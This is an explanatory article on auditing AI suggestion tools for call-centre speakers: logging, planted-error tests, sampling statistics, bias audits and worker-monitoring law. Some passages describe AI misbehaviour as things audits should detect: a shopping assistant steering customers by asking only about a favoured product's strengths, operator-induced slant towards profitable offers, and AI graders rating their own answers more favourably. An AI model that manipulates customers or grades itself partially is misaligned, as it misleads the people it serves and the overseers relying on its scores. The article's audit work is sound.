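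Recordings of calls that go well leave out just as much. If the speaker correctly says fourteen days, the recording doesn't show whether he repeated a correct suggestion or overruled a wrong one that his colleagues will believe. It also doesn't show the good suggestions he ignored. Blomberg and colleagues had data on the AI's warnings as well as the calls, so they could identify 22 calls in which a dispatcher missed a cardiac arrest despite a correct warning.

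### Linking each suggestion to the answer

Carter recommends keeping a "flight recorder" for each conversation, with the prompt, the sources, the suggestion, the worker's action and the outcome for the customer. For the refund call, a linked record of this kind would look like this:

| What to keep | In the refund call | What it helps a reviewer find out |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the software | Those in use on Wednesday | Whether errors began with an update |
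| The transcript the system worked from, with the audio | "Ten days" | Whether the speech recogniser misheard |
| The retrieved passage, with the document's version and date | The thirty-day rule, nine months old | Whether the source or the model was wrong |
| The full suggestion | "You have thirty days", with a link | What the speaker saw |
| When it appeared and disappeared | Four seconds after she stopped talking | Whether he could have read it before answering |
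| The speaker's action | Left the link unopened | Whether he looked for evidence |
| The words he used | "Thirty days, so after your holiday is fine" | Whether he corrected the advice or made it firmer |
| What happened later | The shop refused the refund | Whether the answer did harm |

The record should include a copy of the retrieved passage, because a link will lead to the corrected document from Friday onwards. It should also include moments when the system offered nothing, so that reviewers can count what it missed, and actions other than typing. The Alibaba data record when a speaker sent a message in another chat, but Ni and colleagues point out that their method doesn't capture a speaker checking a customer's history or order details. The software should log when a speaker opens the source, because this is one of the few visible signs that they checked a suggestion.

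Speakers paraphrase on telephone calls, so reviewers could compare each answer with the card and label it "same substance", "different substance" or "unclear". If two reviewers often disagree about the same calls, the adoption rate for calls is unreliable.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Someone also needs to act on the logs. IAPP says deployers should be able to produce evidence of oversight, including a named reviewer, the trigger for stepping in and the route for escalating a problem.

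### Why the adoption rate says so little

Suppose two teams each see 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 are wrong, and each team uses 800. The first team uses 792 of the 900 right suggestions and 8 of the wrong ones. The second uses 720 of the right ones and 80 of the wrong ones. Both have an adoption rate of 80%, but the second passes on ten times as many errors.

High adoption isn't a sign of failure either. If only five suggestions in 1,000 were wrong, careful speakers might well use more than 90%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly notes that counting how often people agree with an AI or switch to its answer doesn't show whether they were right to do so. The review found 13 studies that separately measured over-reliance (agreeing with wrong advice) and 8 that measured under-reliance (neglecting correct advice).

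A deployer therefore needs to measure separately how often speakers use right and wrong suggestions, which requires someone who knows the correct answers to judge a sample of them. The pass-through formula can then convert the two rates into the share of errors that reach listeners. Other measures can add to this, but each is incomplete.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
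| Use of right and wrong suggestions, counted separately | Whether speakers tell them apart | Whether they would have given the same answer anyway |
| Decision time | Suggestions that speakers sent before they could have read them | Whether they spent a longer pause checking |
| Edits | Wording that speakers find unsuitable | Errors that survive the edit |
| Omissions | Questions that neither the card nor the speaker raised | Anything the reviewer also overlooks |
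| Complaints | Errors that listeners discover and report | Errors that they never discover |
| Repeat contacts | Problems that persist | Harm that appears after the counting period ends |

Decision time is most useful at the extremes. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a sixty-word card takes fifteen seconds to read, so a speaker who sends it after three seconds has not read it all. A pause of twenty seconds is ambiguous, because the speaker may have opened the policy or answered another customer. Comparing kinds of card is more informative. If speakers take no longer over a card that commits money than over one that gives the opening hours, they probably aren't checking the riskier cards more carefully.

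To find omissions, a reviewer should read the customer's side of the conversation and, before looking at the AI's suggestions, write down what the speaker needed to ask or mention. Seeing the suggestions first may limit what she thinks of, as it may have limited the speaker.

Repeat contacts would be a better measure if the shop counted them for longer than the promised wait, such as ten days for a refund due in five working days. The shop could also compare what speakers told customers with what it later did. If a speaker promised a refund and the returns department then refused it, that is a clear sign of an error, whether or not the customer complains.

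### Planting errors in simulated calls

These measures show how often speakers catch mistakes only if a reviewer has first found them. A deployer can avoid the need for that review by deliberately inserting errors into the suggestions.

Airports have long tested security officers with a system called threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Officers press a button if they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was artificial. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The airport projected threats into 2.9% of bags.

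The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who found more of the projected images also found more of the real items, so the projected images test something relevant. But officers did better on the projected images than in the covert tests, where they found 79% of items. An earlier study of another airport's images found that about a third looked unrealistic. The average score on the projected images also rose over the four years, which may mean that officers had improved or had come to recognise the images. A call centre that reuses its planted errors should expect the same uncertainty about why scores rise.

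Planting errors is riskier on a live call than on a bag scanner, because a speaker who misses one misleads a customer, whereas the gun an officer misses is artificial. Deployers should therefore use simulated calls, with coworkers or a language model playing the customer, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with doctors. In chat, the software could also block a planted error after the speaker clicks "send", but that would still delay a real customer.

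The test should include several kinds of error, such as a misheard number, an invented figure, a missing warning and a true but slanted offer. It should also include sound suggestions, because otherwise a speaker could catch every error by rejecting everything. Buser and colleagues could measure airport officers' detections but not their false alarms, because the airport's data lacked usable figures on the latter. An error that appears in both the card and its source belongs in a separate test of the organisation, since the speaker has little chance of catching it.

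Simulated calls probably overstate how well speakers catch the system's errors. People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, but planting 100 errors at the airport's rate of 2.9% would take more than 3,400 calls. A practical test has to use a much higher rate, which makes people more watchful than they are on ordinary calls. A few covert test calls to the live line, with callers asking questions the system is known to answer badly, would show how large the difference is.

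### How much a test or an audit can prove

Suppose speakers catch 60 of 100 planted errors. The standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049

About two standard errors on each side give a range of roughly 50% to 70%, so if the same team catches 68 errors six months later, the improvement could easily be luck.

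The range is wider if a few speakers supply all the answers, because one careless person can miss many errors. With ten errors for each of ten speakers and a correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, which widens the range to about 47% to 73%.

An audit can also find no errors when some exist. If a share p of chats contain an error, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen chats is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so a reviewer who finds none can't rule out an error rate of about 1%. At a company with 5,000 chats a day, that rate would mean about 50 chats with errors daily.

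This calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI that grades teaching videos, experts caught only 44% of the errors researchers had planted in its output and objected to 10% of the correct output. If the shop's reviewers were no better, they could find no errors in a sample of 300 even if the true error rate were about 2.3%.

A brief fault is even easier to miss. If the shop spreads its 300 reviews over three months, about 13 fall in the four days when the document was out of date. If refund periods come up in 1% of chats, the chance that any of those 13 concerns a refund period is about one in eight. Random samples are good for estimating ordinary error rates, but the shop also has to deliberately review chats on subjects where a rule has just changed or a mistake would be serious.

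### Withholding suggestions and working without them

A deployer can learn what the suggestions change by hiding them in a small, randomly chosen share of conversations. The software still produces and logs each suggestion, so reviewers can compare what speakers say when they see it and when they don't. Showing suggestions to some speakers and hiding them from others, as Alibaba did, prevents speakers from carrying lessons between the two kinds of conversation, as Copenhagen's dispatchers could.

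Hidden suggestions also help to separate influence from coincidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often people accept advice that they would otherwise have disagreed with. In simplified form:

acceptance = (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) ÷ (1 − agreement when hidden)

In a study by Cusacovich and colleagues, Spanish doctors agreed with wrong suggestions 57% of the time when they could see them and 40% when they couldn't. That gives an acceptance rate of 0.17 ÷ 0.60, or about 28%. For right suggestions, the figures were 82% and 64%, which gives an acceptance rate of 50%. The doctors seem to have been more open to good advice than to bad, which we couldn't tell from their raw agreement rates alone. But the samples were small, so the true acceptance rate for wrong suggestions could be close to zero.

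Large deployers can learn much more than small ones from withholding suggestions in some conversations. For example, detecting a fall in repeat contacts from 38% to 37% would take roughly 37,000 conversations in each group. A deployer should not withhold a warning that it already has good reason to think protects people.

To find out whether a speaker could manage a whole shift without the software, the deployer should test him with regular periods of unaided work, perhaps an hour a month, or with a set of simulated calls without cards. Withholding one suggestion at a time doesn't show this. The deployer should choose the hours at random, because a change in workload can otherwise look like a loss of skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study shows. For a beginner, the test should check whether he can handle common problems and recognise an unusual one without help. Speakers should know in advance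 that they will be tested and that a poor result will lead to practice, not punishment.

### Auditing for slant

Auditors usually test for unequal treatment by giving the system the same case in different dialects or accents. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, 2025) did this with Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, and found that it gave worse answers to questions in minoritised dialects of English, and that typing errors widened the gap. A suggestion system may have the same fault. For telephone calls, the audit should use recordings of real accents, since the speech recogniser can cause the difference before the language model receives any text.

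These audits are easy to get wrong. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had language models rewrite American consumers' financial complaints in different voices, then tested which remedy three AI systems chose. Priest instructed the rewriting models to preserve every fact, but one other model judged that 3.3% of the rewrites had changed something material, and a second judged that 11.7% had. In the system Priest analysed most closely, the customer's apparent identity explained only an estimated 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest came from the choice of rewriting model, the paraphrasing, the order of the options and random noise.

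That result suggests little consistent bias against a group, but it also means that two customers with the same problem can get different remedies for no good reason. Priest recommends reporting bias and inconsistency separately. A deployer can start by running each case several times unchanged to see how much the answers vary by chance.

The scoring method can also affect an audit's results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes several studies in which models disadvantaged people with certain names, but also a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. In that replication, switching between rating and ranking applicants changed the results about as much as changing their names did. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found that models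 gave career advice to every group but varied in warmth. An audit should therefore check both the remedy and the tone, and examine what speakers said as well as what the cards suggested.

To detect slant towards the company, auditors need test cases in which they know what would be best for the customer. In half of them, the best option should also be the most profitable one. If the system recommends the most profitable option equally often whether or not it suits the customer, something other than the customer's needs is driving the recommendation. Sales figures can't reveal this. *TourMart* (2026), which proposes an audit for AI travel assistants, points out that steering a traveller to an unsuitable high-margin trip raises sales as much as finding them a better one.

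The auditor also has to look at the questions the system suggests. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) shows in a simulation how a shopping assistant can favour a product by asking only about that product's strongest feature. The customer answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from her answers, but the assistant never asks about what matters most to her. In the refund call, a card that prompts "Would you like something else from our range?" before anyone mentions a refund could have a similar effect.

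The deployer may have caused the slant through its instructions to the model or its choice of training data. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) studies how outsiders might detect this from a system's answers alone when the operator, rather than a hacker, is the source of the harm. Inside a company, the person who runs the audit should at least not have a sales target.

### Noticing a shared error and correcting it

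An alert for shared errors has to group suggestions by their source passage, because a language model may word the same wrong rule differently each time. The most obvious signal, a jump in rejections, can be weak. Suppose 200 cards a week cite the refund rule and speakers normally reject 40 of them. If the rule has changed and speakers remember this for one in twenty of the cards they would otherwise have used, rejections rise to 48. The weekly count normally varies by about six either way, so an automatic alert would probably not trigger.

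A button marked "this is wrong" would make those eight objections much easier to see. Eight reports about one passage in a week are hard to explain by chance, and even one should prompt someone to check the source.

A policy change is the most dependable trigger for retesting. Carter suggests treating updates to the knowledge base like software releases, with version numbers, approvals, effective dates and a way to restore the previous version. The shop could then switch to the new document the moment the rule changes and rerun last week's questions to see whether the old figure still appears.

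If a wrong answer has gone out, the shop should withdraw the card, then search the linked records for everyone who may have heard the answer. The search must cover what speakers said as well as the cards, since some speakers will have corrected the card and others will have given the old rule from memory. Omissions are harder to trace. To find customers who never heard about an exception for used goods, the shop would have to search for people whose situation made it relevant.

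A correction is most useful while the listener can still act on it. If the shop finds its mistake on Friday and texts the customer with the lamp that afternoon, she still has two days to post it, whereas if the shop waits for complaints, it can only offer compensation. The message should state the wrong answer, the right one and what she can do now, and the shop should honour the original promise to anyone who relied on it. If the mistake was in medical advice, a clinic should phone the patients most at risk first and keep trying until it reaches them.

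Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of a high-risk system that may endanger people to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It does not require them to contact people who have already received bad advice.

### Letting an AI grade the conversations

Software can grade every conversation, while human reviewers can grade only a sample. Grading them all would help most with brief faults, like the four-day one that a sample of 300 would probably miss. But an AI grader that checks answers against the outdated document will approve the wrong refund period and mark down the one speaker who remembered the new rule.

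Graders also differ greatly in what they catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, so adding another grader can catch many errors that the first one misses. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. The test did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when a deployer combines graders.

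How much a grader looks up may matter as much as which model it uses. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial drafts, some with one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them with nine lookups. A deployer should ask how many sources a grader opens for each conversation, since one that opens few may be judging little more than whether an answer sounds right.

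A grader may also favour text that resembles its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI models ranked answers to medical questions, and every model ranked its own answers more favourably than other models did. Revealing which model had written each answer changed this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to reduce it. Evidence that graders favour related models is more mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two graders slightly favoured smaller models from their own family, while a third was slightly harsher on those from its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) adds that a grader can appear to favour its own family because that family's answers are better.

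A vendor that supplies both the suggestions and the scores has a conflict of interest even without any of these biases, because high scores for conversations that follow its suggestions help it renew its contract. Even an honest vendor may use the same documents and the same idea of a good answer in both products, so the scoring repeats the mistakes in the suggestions.

A deployer can reduce this risk by grading with a different model and giving it a separately maintained list of current rules. The deployer should also plant errors in the conversations the grader sees, and have people regrade a random sample that includes conversations the grader passed, because reviewers who look only at flagged conversations will never find the errors the grader misses.

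### Limits on watching workers

The linked record shows how long each speaker hesitated, what they opened and when they disagreed with the software. A manager could use it to find bad cards or to discipline people. Speakers who expect discipline will follow the cards and stop reporting bad ones.

Individual scores are also unreliable when they rest on few tests. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences and not chance. Buser and colleagues found that it took about 100 projected images per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, and they recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the officer. That took 214 images on average. If r is the reliability of a test and a new test is k times as long, then:

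new reliability = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

If call-centre tests gave results like the airport's, a speaker's score on 20 planted errors would have a reliability of only about 0.32, so about two thirds of the differences between speakers' scores would be noise. The deployer should therefore publish results for the team and for each kind of error, and give individual results only to the speaker. It should open a named record only after a complaint or a serious mistake, and the speaker should be able to see that record too.

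This approach also makes the system less likely to count as high-risk in the EU. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool is not high-risk if it assesses progress in voluntary training and gives feedback only to the employee. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

Reviewers should judge what the speaker said, not how they seemed to feel. The EU bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety purposes. Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, gives the example that call centres may not use webcams and voice recognition to track their employees' anger. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban doesn't apply to software that infers mood from written text or analyses customers.

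One product often listens to both sides of a call. Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, warns that "sentiment analysis" can mean counting negative words or inferring stress from the voice, and advises buyers to ask what the tool infers. A deployer that analyses callers' voices should make sure the software does not also analyse the speaker's. It also should not rely on calling the analysis "coaching". Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines seem to allow emotion recognition for training if it has no effect on the employment relationship, but that the Act itself contains no such exemption.

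Data protection law can also restrict these tools. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken privacy rules by using AI to recognise the emotions of employees and customers. It ordered the bank to stop including emotions in its voice analysis.

The recordings contain customers' addresses, illnesses and bank details. Auditors rarely need these, so they can work from copies without names or account numbers. The deployer can keep a separate key that links the copies to customers, so it can find people who need a correction. It should set a date for deleting the records. It should also decide whether the vendor may see them or train on them, an issue over which callers in California are suing.

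### Where a small deployer should start

A shop with ten speakers can't run a trial with tens of thousands of conversations, but the most useful measures are also fairly cheap. In order of priority, it should:

1. Keep the linked record, and name one person who can withdraw a card immediately. Without the record, the shop can't trace an error or find the people who heard it.
2. Update the source document at the moment a rule changes, then search for the old rule in recent conversations and correct anyone who heard it too late.
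3. Give speakers a button for reporting wrong cards, and tell them what happened to each report.
4. Review about 30 conversations a month with the card and its source alongside, half chosen at random and half about money or safety.
5. Run simulated calls with planted errors and sound suggestions twice a year, and look at the team's result. Even 100 errors give only a rough figure, but they will show which kinds of mistake nearly everyone misses.
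6. Run about 20 paired cases through the software before launch and after each change of model, to look for slant towards the company or against some customers. This takes no speaker's time.
7. Schedule an hour of unaided work a month, starting with people who learned the job with the software.
8. Leave AI grading and randomly withheld suggestions until last, because the first needs an independent check and the second needs far more conversations than the shop has.

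A clinic or an emergency line should move the simulated calls up to second place and run them before the system goes live, because a correction made after launch may come too late for a patient.
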